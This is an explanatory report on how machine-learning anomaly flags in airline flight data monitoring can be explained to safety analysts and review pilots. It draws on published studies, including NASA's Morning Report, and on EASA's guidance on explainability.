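# Explaining machine-learning flags on flights to safety analysts and flight operations experts

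## Flagged flights and the people who review them

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine analysis of data recorded on ordinary airline flights to find safety problems before they cause an accident. In the United States it is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). It began in the 1970s, when operators of the Hawker Siddeley Trident adopted quick access flight data recorders, according to Oehling and Barry's *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring* (2019). European and British rules require airlines to run an FDM programme, while American airlines join voluntarily, on terms the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004).

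For most of that history, experts decided in advance what would count as a problem, and software searched the recordings for it. With machine learning, a model first picks out flights that look unusual, and a person then works out whether they matter. That person often starts with very little information.

### What an aircraft records

Sensors throughout the aircraft send readings to an acquisition unit, which passes them to a recorder. The crash-protected flight data recorder is mainly for accident investigators. FDM usually relies on a second device, the quick access recorder, and airline staff can collect its data by memory card or wireless link. Each recorded quantity, such as airspeed, heading, pitch angle or engine speed, is called a parameter.

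A modern jet produces nearly one gigabyte of raw data per flight, according to NASA researchers Oza and Stephens in *Data-Driven Safety* (2021). Oehling and Barry worked with an airline of about three hundred aircraft that recorded between 150 and 2,000 parameters per flight, most of them sampled between one and eight times a second. The airline operated more than a thousand flights a day, so nobody could read through all the recordings.

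The recording is large but has gaps. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lists several in *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*: the recorder does not capture everything the crew saw, a recorded value may come from a different source than the cockpit instrument used, and the sampling rate may be too low for an accurate reading. More broadly, *CAP 739* (2013), the CAA's main guide to flight data monitoring (FDM), states that FDM data show what happened on a flight, but an analyst needs other information to understand why.

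### Exceedances, flags and anomaly scores

The established way to search flight data is exceedance detection, in which software raises an event, called an exceedance, when recorded parameters cross limits that experts set in advance. One FAA example is a descent rate above 1,000 feet per minute on approach. Many exceedances have grades of severity. For example, if an airline's procedures require the aircraft to be ready for landing by 1,000 feet above the airfield, the CAA suggests triggers at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet, ranging from normal to exceptional. A typical airline has more than a hundred such rules, and the industry trusts them.

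Oehling and Barry describe two weaknesses of rules that flag flights for crossing a set limit. The first is that a limit that is too lax can go uncorrected for years, because staff rarely look at flights without events. A limit that is too strict gets corrected because it produces a stream of false events. The second weakness is that a rule can only catch what its designer imagined.

A machine-learning system works without such rules. It measures how much each flight in a large set of past flights, the comparison group, differs from the rest. It then assigns an anomaly score, a number that ranks how unusual the flight is, or how unusual one phase of it is, such as take-off, climb, approach or landing. Flights that score high enough are flagged, meaning they are selected for a person to review. Flights within the normal range of the comparison group are called nominal flights.

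Oehling and Barry's own system scored each approach using six measurements: distance to the side of the runway centreline, height, airspeed, the angle between the aircraft's track and the runway, the angle of descent, and acceleration along the flight path. They took these at each of the last ten nautical miles before landing, which gave sixty numbers per approach. To put feet and knots on a common scale, they subtracted the average from each number and divided by the standard deviation. Each approach then became a point in a space of sixty dimensions. An algorithm called Local Outlier Probability compared the density of approaches around that point with the density around its neighbours. An approach in a dense area scored near 0, and one in much emptier surroundings than its neighbours scored near 1. They ran this on about 1.1 million approaches and sent those scoring 0.99 or more to the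 airline's reviewers.

An exceedance labelled "approach speed high at 1,000 feet" identifies the parameter, the phase and the height, and it is based on a limit that an expert chose for a reason. The reviewer may still decide that the event does not matter, but knows at once where to look and what the concern is. If a flag comes with a score of 0.994 instead, the reviewer knows that something about the approach was rare, but cannot tell from the score which of the sixty numbers made it rare, at what distance from the runway, or whether the cause was one large departure or a dozen small ones. The score is an estimate of the probability that the approach is an outlier, not that it is dangerous, and outliers can be perfectly safe.

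In a real case from the same study, an Airbus A320 landing at a coastal airport in western Europe triggered five exceedances of medium severity, including late flaps, late landing gear and an unstable approach. The airline reviewed only exceedances of high severity, so nobody looked at the flight until the model gave it a score of about 0.99. A review pilot then rated it close to the most serious approaches in the exercise. The model had done well, but its sixty measurements did not include flap and gear positions, so even a complete explanation of its calculation would have left out two of the facts a pilot would mention first.

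Oza and Stephens separate statistical anomalies, which are rare, from operational ones, which are real problems. This report uses "operationally significant" for the second kind, meaning that experts judge them to be a real safety concern. In *APMS 3.0 Flight Analyst Guide* (2004), a guide to NASA's software, Jay, Prothero and colleagues warn that even flights in the most atypical category do not necessarily have a safety problem, and tell analysts to treat them as starting points for investigation.

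### Who does the reviewing

Triage means sorting flagged flights into those to dismiss, watch or investigate. Several people share this work, and each knows things the others do not. At a small airline, one person may fill most of the roles; the CAA mentions a single person running the programme for a fleet of about five aircraft.

The FDM analyst runs the system day to day and knows the data best. An experienced analyst has seen enough ordinary recordings to notice when a trace looks wrong. The CAA's examples include an accelerometer that sticks and reads 1.3g on a parked aircraft instead of 1.0g. The analyst may know much less about why a crew would fly an approach in a particular way.

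The review pilot, who at some airlines is a senior or training captain on the fleet concerned, has that knowledge. The CAA calls the role flight operations interpreter, and the job is to put the data into context using knowledge of the aircraft, routes, airfields and company procedures. The airline in Oehling and Barry's study had ten review pilots, who spent between a third and a half of their duty time on flight data and the rest flying. They averaged more than fifteen years of active flying and more than ten in FDM. Review pilots' judgement is the best standard available for whether a flight was a safety concern, but it is not perfect. Oehling and Barry knew of no academic research on how far review pilots agree, and in their data two reviewers gave slightly different severity ratings to the same occurrence.

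In the FAA's scheme, the people who review flagged flights belong to, or report to, a monitoring team drawn from the airline and its pilots. The team reviews events, decides whether they are valid and recommends corrective action. An engineer who knows the engines, structure and systems usually contributes too, because some of what looks like odd flying has a technical cause.

Safety analysts and flight operations experts who review a flagged flight may not simply call the crew. FDM depends on pilots trusting that the airline will not use the recordings against them, so programmes hide the crew's identity from almost everyone. The exception is the gatekeeper, typically a line captain chosen by the pilots' association. The CAA describes the gatekeeper as the only person allowed to link identifying data to an event, and FAA guidance requires the gatekeeper's agreement before anyone follows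 up with an individual pilot. By talking to the crew, the gatekeeper can learn things that the recordings do not contain, such as what air traffic control asked for, what the weather looked like from the cockpit and what the crew were trying to do.

The safety manager sits above them and, under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, is responsible for identifying and assessing safety issues and for passing them to whoever runs the process concerned, such as training or maintenance. The safety manager sees the flag last, usually as a summary, and has to weigh it against everything else the airline could work on.

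### How a review can end

A review can have any of six outcomes, or several at once.

- Recording error. In some of Oehling and Barry's flagged approaches the recorded track had dropped to zero for a few moments. The software then computed an impossible angle to the runway, about 280 degrees in one case, and the model duly found the approach extraordinary.
- Harmless rarity. The data are sound and the flight was unusual, but for a benign reason such as uncommon weather or an instruction from air traffic control.
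- Maintenance question. A very hard landing may have damaged the aircraft, and engineers need to inspect it. This is the most urgent outcome. The CAA would ideally have a basic check of the data done before the aircraft flies again.
- Crew contact. The recording leaves the reason open, and the gatekeeper asks the pilots. The conversation may lead to extra training, which both the CAA and the airlines' agreements with pilots treat as a safety measure and never as a punishment, or to praise for a well-handled emergency.
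- New exceedance definition. The flag has exposed something that no existing rule covers, and the airline writes one, so that the next case arrives with a label.
- Trend to watch. One flight proves little, but the reviewer records it so that a cluster at one runway, on one aircraft or after one change of procedure will show up later.

Reviewers can rate the same manoeuvre differently. Oehling and Barry's model flagged three approaches in which the aircraft flew a full circle on its final approach. No exceedance existed for this because neither the airline's FDM staff nor their software supplier had thought of it. On a scale from a (most severe) to f, the reviewers gave the lowest of the three turns a c and the highest an e. The ratings differed mainly because of height above the ground, and a reviewer who saw only that all three turns were rare would have had no basis for rating them differently.

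A single event can also have several outcomes. The CAA describes a hard landing after which engineers checked the aircraft's structure and found no damage, flight operations staff interviewed the crew, the airline rewrote its briefing for that airfield, and analysts continued to monitor the runway for further hard landings.

### What a wrong decision costs

A reviewer can wrongly dismiss a flagged flight or wrongly escalate it. The CAA warns of the danger of both doing nothing about a real risk and acting on one that never existed.

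Wrongly dismissing a flag can, at worst, lead to an accident that the airline had the data to prevent. Short of that, a damaged aircraft may stay in service, or a hazard may persist and endanger another crew. A safe landing is poor evidence that all was well. The CAA gives the example of a long touchdown after a hurried approach that ended without an overrun only because braking on that runway happened to be good. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol, British investigators found that the airline's past data contained an unusually high rate of hard landings on one runway there. The airline's analysts had totalled the figures by airport, and at that level nothing stood out. They missed a pattern rather than a single flag, but here too, information that called for action went unused until after the incident.

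Wrongly escalating a flag does less harm per case than wrongly dismissing one, but it happens more easily, since only a minority of flags prove significant. It takes up the time of review pilots, who also have to fly. It can ground a sound aircraft for inspection, or prompt a change of procedure that moves risk elsewhere in the operation. A crew may also face an awkward conversation about a flight on which they did nothing wrong. The CAA calls trust between management and flight crew the foundation of a successful programme, and repeated groundless enquiries would probably weaken it. Reviewers cannot avoid the decision by waiting, either. For offshore helicopter operations, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2025) sets a target of validating at least 80 per cent of significant FDM events within fifteen days of detection.

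### What the reviewer needs from the system

Oehling and Barry argued that it matters little in this field if a model like theirs gives no reasons. An expert has to check every event by hand anyway, because sensors fail and circumstances vary, so the model only has to identify the flight. This is reasonable for an airline with ten review pilots and 134 flags from three years of flying. It is less convincing where there are many flags, or when a reviewer finds nothing odd in a flagged flight and has to decide whether the flight was fine or they missed something.

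Those who want to give the reviewer more disagree about what a good explanation is. One view is that it should compare the flight with normal ones, for instance by plotting its speed against the usual range for similar aircraft on the same approach, and leave the reviewing pilot to judge the difference. Another is that it should use attribution, which divides the anomaly score among parameters or moments, so that the reviewer can see how much of a score of 0.994 came from, say, excess height four miles out. A third is that the explanation should be in operational terms, for example, that the aircraft was high and fast and the crew configured it late, and that a plot or a breakdown of the score is not enough. The approaches can coexist, and NASA's Morning Report, the 2004 tool that Jay and colleagues document, already had basic forms of all three.

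It is disputed whether any of these explanations improves decisions. A good explanation might let an analyst take only a minute to dismiss a flag caused by a faulty sensor, or help a pilot find a low turn among hundreds of traces. But an explanation might also make a mistaken flag look well founded, leaving the reviewer more confident in the tool and no better at judging the flight.

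## What an analyst must establish before acting on a flag

Whatever form an explanation takes, the reviewer needs it to answer these questions about the flight, in roughly this order. Are the data valid? Which parameters were unusual, when, by how much, and in which phase of flight? Which other flights were they compared with? What were the weather, the aircraft's mass, the runway and the traffic? Is it a safety concern, and who can act on it? This order saves work because an early answer can end the review; if the recorder failed, for example, the reviewer does not need to look up the wind.

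Two published studies followed machine-learning flags through to an expert's verdict in enough detail to show where each question comes in.

### What reviewers found in two sets of flags

Oehling and Barry drew their landing approaches from 1.2 million flights. The average score was about 0.3, but it was 0.56 among flights with an exceedance serious enough for the airline to review, so scores tended to be higher on flights with problems the airline already looked for. The 134 flags amounted to about one in every 8,200 approaches.

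The review pilots rated these flags by the same method as ordinary exceedances, which the airline had adapted from the Aviation Risk Management Solutions scheme. The reviewer considers the most credible accident the event could have caused and how effective the remaining barriers against it were. Weaker barriers move the rating closer to "a", the most severe. Oehling and Barry counted a flight as safety-relevant if its rating was "d" or worse.

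| Result of review | High-severity exceedances | Machine-learning flags |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,636 | 134 |
| Rated d or more severe | 1,982 (23%) | 22 (16%) |
| Data error, unwanted trigger or other technical problem | 6,171 (71%) | 27 (20%) |
| Rated less severe than d, or judged irrelevant to safety | 483 (6%) | 85 (63%) |

The exceedance rules wasted less of the pilots' time, as expected after fifteen years of tuning. But the airline's exceedance reviews had picked up only five of the 22 serious flags, so the other 17 were new to the airline. One was an Airbus A320 approach to a major European hub that had triggered only medium-severity events, for late flaps and late landing gear. The pilots rated it b–c, the same as the coastal A320 approach described earlier. Another three flights, rated between c–d and e, had made avoidance manoeuvres on final approach, for which the airline had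 no suitable exceedance.

Reviewers also dismiss exceedances and flags for different reasons. They mostly reject exceedances because of bad data or unwanted triggers, whereas most of the flags they review show real but unusual flying, and deciding that it was harmless takes more knowledge of the operation. (The 85 in the last row is what remains after subtracting the 27 known data errors, and it may include a few more errors.)

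Nobody knows how many serious approaches both methods missed. Oehling and Barry estimated that, even on pessimistic assumptions, only about one flight in a thousand has a safety-relevant occurrence, so a pilot would have to review tens or hundreds of thousands of flights, nearly all uneventful, to find out how many.

In the other study, *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Jasra, Valentino and colleagues (2025) at the University of Malta used old airline recordings that NASA had anonymized and released in 2012. They took 674 landings at Detroit by a single aircraft and scored the last three minutes of each on 132 parameters. Their score, the Local Outlier Factor, compares densities in the same way as Oehling and Barry's, but it has no upper limit, and a value of 1 or less counts as normal. A threshold of 1 flagged 115 flights, many of which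 the experts considered standard. The team then applied Tukey's method, a statistical rule for finding extreme values, to the scores. This hybrid method raised the threshold to 1.4005 and cut the flags to 26, of which the experts confirmed 25.

That is a far higher proportion than 22 out of 134, but the two figures measure different things. The Malta experts confirmed that a flight was anomalous, whether because of the crew, the weather or an engine, while Oehling and Barry's pilots had to see a safety concern. The Malta experts also reviewed only the 26 flagged flights and the next 20 by score, and presumed the other 69 to be normal. The airline industry's ordinary rules for a stable approach also caught 22 of the 25 confirmed flights. Jasra and colleagues credit the validation to one of their own authors, an employee of a company called QuAero. The more useful part of the study is its five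 descriptions of cases where expert review added to the score.

### Are the data valid?

To tell whether the aircraft or a sensor behaved strangely, the reviewer needs the raw trace of the unusual parameter around the flagged moment, next to the traces of related parameters. A score does not distinguish between unusual aircraft behavior and a sensor problem.

Oehling and Barry describe two common faults in recorded data. In one, the recorder loses a stretch of data and the readings on either side join up, so the aircraft seems to change speed or height instantly. In the other, an unavailable parameter alternates rapidly between its minimum and maximum, such as an airspeed flipping between 0 and 512 knots. They filtered out values that made no physical sense, including airspeeds below 82 or above 395 knots and descents steeper than 15 degrees. The filters removed 225 flights but missed the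 27 with a momentary zero in the recorded track, although each of these errors was obvious to anyone who saw the trace.

*Flight data monitoring, analysis techniques and principles* (2021), a good-practice document from the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum (EOFDM), a voluntary industry group, describes less obvious faults. A parameter can freeze partway through a flight or carry a constant offset from the true value. An offset is probably the hardest to spot on a single flight, because every reading looks plausible. The forum suggests checking whether parameters agree with each other. For example, if groundspeed is increasing, the accelerometer should show forward acceleration, and if the aircraft banks right, the heading should turn right.

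Even a correct reading can mislead someone who does not know what it measures. In EOFDM's example, a parameter named "flap position" might record the position of the flaps or of the lever that commands them. Radio altimeters usually do not work above 2,500 feet, and airspeed is usually invalid below 40 knots. A reviewer who misses such a limit may have the gatekeeper ask a crew about something that never happened.

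### What was unusual, when, and in which phase?

Once the data have been confirmed as sound, the reviewer needs to know which parameters deviated, when, and by how much. The size of each deviation should be in feet, knots or seconds, the units used in the airline's procedures. The anomaly score is a poor substitute for these measurements. It is also not a percentile, although Oehling and Barry described their cut-off of 0.99 as taking the top 1 per cent. By their own figures, 1 per cent of approaches scored 0.8 or more, and far fewer reached 0.99.

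The hybrid method in Malta produced a list of contributing parameters and a score for each moment. For a flight from Lexington to Detroit on 7 November 2002, the list contained the fan and core speeds of engine three and the air brake, a panel that slows the aircraft. The score was high between 120 and 80 seconds before touchdown. From the list and the score, the experts could see, without having to read all 132 traces, that the crew had used the air brake heavily to slow down from a high, fast approach.

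For a flight from Cincinnati on 18 January 2001, the size of each deviation mattered as much as which parameters were flagged. The landing gear came down 60 seconds before touchdown, and the flaps reached their final setting less than 40 seconds before it. The aircraft passed 500 feet about 50 seconds before touchdown, so it was below that height before its flaps were set for landing. At one point it was descending at 1,400 feet per minute, nearly double the suggested 750.

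A list of parameters can also mislead an analyst. On a short flight from Flint to Detroit, the method listed the landing gear, the flaps and the sensor that detects weight on the wheels. An analyst reading that list would look for a problem with how the crew had configured the aircraft. The experts compared the flight's path with others between the same two airports and found that the aircraft had approached from a different direction, which they attributed to weather or traffic. They classed the flag as a false positive.

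The phase of flight matters because a normal value in one phase can be alarming in another. Software usually sets the boundaries between phases, and it can get them wrong. In one of EOFDM's examples, an aircraft leaves the runway quickly on a high-speed taxiway, and a poorly placed boundary between landing and taxiing makes the taxi speed measurement unreliable. In another, the software detects a flight only once the aircraft is airborne, so it may miss a rejected take-off.

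The reviewer also has to know how the system aligned the flights for comparison. Oehling and Barry compared aircraft at the same distance from the runway. Jasra and colleagues compared them at the same number of seconds before touchdown, arguing that time shows how long a crew had to react. They acknowledge that airlines write most approach procedures in terms of height or distance. A reviewer who learns that something was odd 80 seconds before touchdown still has to work out how high the aircraft was before checking it against the procedure.

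### Compared with which flights?

A flight is unusual only relative to a comparison group, and the two studies chose very different groups. Oehling and Barry pooled flights from six aircraft fleets and 895 runways. They could do this because they measured each aircraft's position relative to its landing runway and expected fleets with different approach speeds to form separate clusters. The Malta study's main comparison used one aircraft at one airport.

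Each choice can produce misleading flags. In a large pool, an approach that every crew flies at one awkward airport may look rare. In a small group, a few ordinary flights by an uncommon route can look extreme. If an aircraft is compared only with its own past, the model may treat a long-standing fault as normal. Jasra and colleagues found that their threshold also depended on the arrival airport and the number of flights in the analysis. The same landing could therefore be flagged in one group but not in another.

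The reviewer needs to know at least the aircraft types, airports, runways and dates in the group the flight was compared with, and how many flights that group contains. Without these details, the reviewer can't tell whether the flight is unusual for its runway, which could be worth a phone call, or unusual for the airline as a whole, which could just mean that the airline rarely flies there.

### What were the conditions?

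Flight recorders are good at showing where the aircraft went, what its systems were doing and what the crew did with the controls. According to EOFDM, they can show very little about other traffic, air traffic control messages, visibility, crew fatigue or structural damage. Both EOFDM and the CAA advise against relying on flight data alone, and the Malta cases support that advice.

On 22 April 2001, a flight from Birmingham, Alabama, was approaching Detroit when it drifted off the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway centreline. The crew took almost a minute to correct this and lowered the landing gear and flaps late. The method listed two parameters, the deviation from the beam and the drift angle, the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going. Those parameters alone could have indicated poor flying. The experts then found that the wind direction had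 swung from 20 to 65 degrees in about half a minute, shortly before the aircraft went off course, and that the wind speed had reached 17 knots. They concluded that the crew had reacted late to a sudden change in the weather but had kept the aircraft safely under control.

The recording included wind data, but Jasra and colleagues had deliberately left changing weather parameters out of the model so that it would treat all flights alike. They expected weather to show up through its effects on other parameters. It did, but those effects alone did not reveal the cause. Even a completely faithful explanation of what this model computed could not have included the wind.

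An aircraft's mass matters mainly because it affects the correct landing speed. Crews set their landing speed about 30 per cent above the speed at which the wing would stall, and a heavier aircraft stalls at a higher speed. Oehling and Barry's sixty measurements included airspeed but not mass, so their score could not distinguish a heavy aircraft at the right speed from a light one flying too fast. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs the target speed for that landing.

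Whether a flagged flight was at risk can depend on the length of the runway. EOFDM points out that excessive groundspeed on crossing the start of the runway poses no immediate risk if the runway is much longer than the aircraft needs. On a short runway, the same speed could lead to an overrun.

Other traffic is usually the hardest condition to establish. For the three avoidance manoeuvres in Oehling and Barry's study, the recorded track shows the aircraft swerving but not what the crew wanted to avoid. Position signals broadcast by other aircraft or the crew's report may help. To match either to the flight, the analyst needs the correct aircraft, date and time in the flight data, so EOFDM asks airlines to have procedures for identifying flights correctly.

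### Is it a safety concern?

On the flights from Cincinnati and Birmingham, the crews extended both the landing gear and the flaps late. The experts judged the Cincinnati flight's approach to carry a heightened risk because the aircraft was too fast and low with its engines at idle, which can end with the aircraft running off the runway. They accepted the Birmingham flight's approach as a disturbance that the crew had managed. The two approaches differed in the cause, the aircraft's energy and how much control the crew still had, which a list of late actions would not have shown.

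A high anomaly score does not establish that a flight was unsafe. All 134 flags in Oehling and Barry's study scored between 0.99 and 1, but the review pilots' verdicts ranged from b–c to no safety relevance. An airline that reviewed the flags in order of score would have been ranking them by differences of less than 0.01, which had no established relation to danger.

To apply the severity method, the reviewer needs to know the most credible accident and what could still have prevented it. For an unstable approach, that includes the height at which the crew regained control, the length of runway left, any cockpit warnings, and whether the crew could still have gone around. Much of this is in the recording, but someone with operational knowledge has to look for it.

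### Who can act on it?

The right response to a flag depends on its cause, which one flight may not reveal. The method flagged an aircraft's flight from Lexington to Detroit on 7 November 2002 and its flight from Nashville to Minneapolis the day before. In both cases, the parameters behind the flag belonged to engine three. An analyst who saw only the Detroit landing might have sent it to the training department as a case of heavy air brake use. The two flights together suggest a problem for the engineers, and the experts recommended an inspection.

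Even so, the recording leaves the cause uncertain. On the Minneapolis approach, the power lever for engine three was at idle for the last three minutes. Jasra and colleagues read this as an engine slow to respond to the throttle, but the crew may have left the lever there on purpose because they already knew about a problem. The maintenance log or a conversation with the pilots would settle the question, but neither was available because the recordings were anonymous and more than twenty years old. The cause is also uncertain for the Cincinnati flight, where the researchers suspected a faulty air brake but said someone would need to speak to air traffic control and the crew. The expert explanations in this study are informed readings of the data that nobody confirmed.

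Safety analysts and flight operations experts need different things from the same flag. The analyst wants to know whether a flagged event has happened before on the same aircraft, at the same runway or since the last change of procedure. They also want to know how severe it was each time and whether the system would reliably flag it again. EOFDM notes that repeated events can reveal poor training or a habit of ignoring the criteria for a stable approach. Because one flight cannot show this, the analyst needs consistent labels and a record of earlier flags to count.

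The flight operations expert wants to reconstruct the approach as the crew experienced it: what the instruments showed, what air traffic control had asked for, what the pilots did and in what order, and how much time they had. A ranking of parameters is little help because it leaves out the order of events. The recorded data may also differ from what the cockpit displayed, as the CAA warns. In EOFDM's example, the recorder stores the pitch angle from one sensor system, while the cockpit display takes account of three. If the sensors disagreed, the pilots may have responded sensibly to a pitch angle that was not recorded.

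### What EASA expects of an explanation

European guidance on explaining machine-learning outputs in aviation is still largely provisional. The main text is the concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published Issue 02 in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive or detailed guidance. One part covers explainability for development and for analysis after operations, and another, under human factors, covers what EASA calls operational explainability. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August.

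Binding requirements may follow by another route. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) to fit aviation to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal is aimed first at the aviation domains listed in Article 108 of the Act, and EASA hopes to extend the framework to others later. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would carry the general framework into the regulations for each domain. EASA's (2026) paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but does not list a second.

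That conference paper states the current expectation: "The level of explanation should be fit for the safety and operational context." Users, organisations and authorities should have the information they need to understand the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. This expectation does not specify which parameters to show for a flagged flight or which comparison group to name.

The guidance appears broad enough to cover tools that analyse safety data on the ground. Issue 02 covers safety-related applications in every domain under the EU's main aviation safety regulation, and EASA names safety data analysis as a current use of AI. A system that flags flights for a person to review seems to fit the guidance's Level 1, in which AI supports a person's analysis or decisions. But the safety-management examples in Issue 02 concern a central database of occurrence reports, the capture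 of data from safety reports, and automatic risk classification, not flight data monitoring.

EASA's position on tool qualification may be the more practical test for an airline. Qualification means formal evidence that a tool is fit for its task. EASA proposes that a tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

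A review pilot who goes back to the raw data checks the flag independently, but reading only the tool's own explanation arguably does not count as an independent check. Nobody reviews the model's decision not to flag a flight, but if the airline runs the model alongside its exceedance rules, as Oehling and Barry intended, those rules still cover the unflagged flights. If the airline switched the rules off, it would be relying on the model alone for those flights, and under EASA's proposal the case for qualifying the tool would be much stronger.

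## Showing the flight against comparable normal flights

The simplest way to explain a flag is to plot the flight over similar past flights, phase by phase. Supporters of this approach think an expert who sees this comparison can work out the rest of the explanation from experience.

### Why a plot might be enough

A flag marks a flight as different from others, and plotting that flight against comparable normal flights lets the reviewer check the difference in the recorded data. An explanation of the model's calculations can be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates what the model computed. The plot avoids this problem because it shows only flight data. It also works with any model, so the airline can keep using it after changing models.

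A plot also shows the size and order of the deviations, which are lost in a score. The trace from a sensor with a constant offset looks plausible on its own, but plotted with comparable flights, it runs parallel to their range and outside it. Comparable flights also show local habits, such as every crew crossing a certain point at the same speed as the flagged flight. Chidester (2004), in *Example Application of The Aviation Performance Measuring System (APMS)*, points out that some exceedances occur routinely at particular locations, and that an airline does not know in advance how common they are.

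It may be better to leave the judgement to the review pilot, mainly because the pilot knows things the recording lacks, such as the usual arrival at that airfield or what a controller probably asked for. Any verdict from the software would leave these out.

### How NASA's Morning Report works

NASA's Morning Report, a tool from 2004, was an early attempt to produce such comparisons routinely. It processed new recordings overnight and gave the analyst a list of atypical flights in the morning. Chidester, who directed the project, describes how it produced that list from the raw data.

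1. For each parameter in each phase of flight, the software calculates 18 values. Two are the readings at the start and end of the phase. The other 16 are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of four quantities: the parameter itself, its slope, its acceleration (how fast the slope changes) and its noise. With 39 parameters, that makes 702 numbers per phase.
2. Many of these numbers rise and fall together. A flight with a high average speed, for example, usually has a high maximum speed too. Principal components analysis replaces them with a smaller set of uncorrelated dimensions, each a weighted combination of the originals.
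3. Cluster analysis groups flights that lie close together in those dimensions.
4. The software calculates an atypicality score from the flight's distance to the centre of all the flights and from how common its cluster is. A flight far from the centre, in a cluster with few members, scores high.
5. The analyst receives the most extreme 5 per cent of flights, with a plain-language description of what made each one atypical.

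The software then plots the parameters that contributed most to the score. In *Atypical Event and Typical Pattern Detection within Complex Systems* (Amidan and Ferryman, 2005), analysts could plot an atypical flight against the typical ones, or compare one cluster with another or with all the clusters combined. One version of the plot had a background grid of boxes shaded from grey to black according to how many flights had that value at that time.

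Reviewers need the plots because the score leaves out some of the timing. The 18 values include the highest airspeed in a phase but not when it occurred. Two approaches could have similar values even though one crew slowed down early and the other late, and a reviewer would have to look at the trace to tell them apart.

Below about 18,000 feet, the software compared each flight only with others using the same departure or arrival airport. Above that, it compared each flight with all the others, because the airport matters less during cruise.

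### What the Morning Report found at three airlines

Chidester's team applied the tool to 16,493 flights by Boeing 737s and 757s, using only airports with at least 100 departures and arrivals in the data. They examined every flight in the most extreme 5 per cent that had at least one phase in the most extreme 1 per cent for that phase, airport, airline and aircraft.

Their most useful finding concerned high-energy arrivals, in which aircraft were well above the desired descent path between 10,000 and 2,500 feet or began the approach unusually fast. These aircraft had 10 to 30 per cent more energy to lose before landing than a normal three-degree descent requires. Almost all unstable approaches began this way. But in more than half of the high-energy arrivals, the crews brought the aircraft back within the criteria for a stabilised approach, which limit speed, path and configuration close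 to the ground. Other crews abandoned the approach before breaking those criteria.

An exceedance rule for unstable approaches would miss the flights that recovered, although they started with the same problem. Chidester suggests that airspace constraints may be the cause, in which case retraining crews on the last 1,000 feet would not fix it. An airline could instead count high-energy arrivals by airport and runway to see where they cluster. Most flights whose traces are far above their peers' at 8,000 feet still land normally, so a reviewer of a single flight can't tell from such a trace alone that the landing was abnormal.

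Some of the other flags were useful in smaller ways. On certain take-offs the aircraft lifted off at unusually high speed, but not fast enough to trigger the airlines' exceedance rules, and Chidester suggested that the airlines might lower their limits. Many flags marked harmless differences, such as light aircraft climbing faster than heavy ones, or some crews using reduced power on take-off, which is an approved way to save money.

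Most of these events had not triggered exceedances. However, Chidester does not say how many flights were in any category, so the proportion of flags worth an analyst's time is unknown. The people who judged the flights had also built the tool.

### The easyJet study

In *Comparative Analyses of Operational Flights with AirFASE and The Morning Report Tools*, Maille and Statler (2009) ran the Morning Report and an airline's usual exceedance software on the same flights. Maille worked at ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, and Statler at NASA. EasyJet supplied data from all 289 of its Airbus A319 flights between two European cities over about six months. The 210 flights from the first four months formed the baseline, and both tools analysed the remaining 79.

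The exceedance software, AirFASE, found 258 events in the 79 flights. Nineteen of these events, on 18 flights, were of high severity. The Morning Report put five flights in its highest level of atypicality for at least one phase. Only one flight, FL_02, had a high-severity exceedance and a highly atypical phase for the same reason. It flew faster and descended more quickly than the baseline on final approach.

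The table sets out what the Morning Report made of each type of high-severity exceedance, and the explanation that Maille and Statler give.

| Exceedance | Events | Result in the Morning Report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach speed high at 1,000 feet | 8 | One found, at the highest level | The settings lacked the target speed for each landing |
| Taxi speed | 7 | None found | The study left out taxiing |
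| Collision-avoidance warning | 1 | Not found | The settings lacked this warning |
| High rate of descent on approach | 1 | Not found | Such descents were common on this route |
| Short flare (the pitch-up just before touchdown) | 1 | Found, at the lowest level | The baseline contained similar landings |
| Climb speed high | 1 | Found, at the middle level | Full-power take-off, unusual in the baseline |

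The Morning Report missed 16 of the 19 events. It missed fifteen because of what the researchers had left out of the settings, and an airline could change those settings. The other miss, the high rate of descent, is more serious because adding a parameter would not have helped.

A reviewer with both AirFASE and the Morning Report's plots would know what happened in the climb-speed event and have a good idea why. AirFASE identified that the aircraft was too fast just after take-off. The plots also showed high fuel flow and strong acceleration from the start of the take-off run, from which Maille and Statler concluded that the crew had used full power where most crews on that route used less.

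### Reading three flagged flights

Maille and Statler then looked at the highly atypical phases that had no matching high-severity exceedance. One of them, on FL_20, was a landing with late and unusually hard braking. AirFASE had recorded it as a low-severity event but had found nothing in the corresponding phases of the other three flights.

FL_22 is the best example of what an expert can learn from a plot. The aircraft began its take-off at normal power, and about 15 seconds later the fuel flow to both engines jumped to the full-power level. Both levels had been seen on this route, since a few baseline flights had used full power throughout, but changing from one to the other during take-off was unusual. The plot makes this obvious because the trace crosses from one group of flights to another, whereas a fixed limit on fuel flow would not have caught it.

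The researchers then plotted the acceleration and the throttle. The acceleration had been falling gradually when the crew moved the throttle slightly. It rose a little, then began to fall again, and the crew then selected full power. Maille and Statler read this as a possible wind shear, a sudden change of wind, to which the crew reacted quickly and well. This is a plausible guess, but a crew who realised during the take-off run that they had set too little power for the aircraft's weight might have produced a similar trace, which would call for a different response from the airline. To tell which happened, someone would have to check the weather or ask the crew through the gatekeeper.

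On FL_19, fuel flow to both engines followed a strange pattern for about 30 seconds during the climb, and forward acceleration followed a similar one. Maille and Statler thought a recording error was very unlikely. A recorder fault should have affected every parameter and a sensor fault only one, but the disturbance appeared in fuel flow, engine speed and acceleration, which are physically linked. They suspected the fuel controller and recommended searching more flights for the same pattern.

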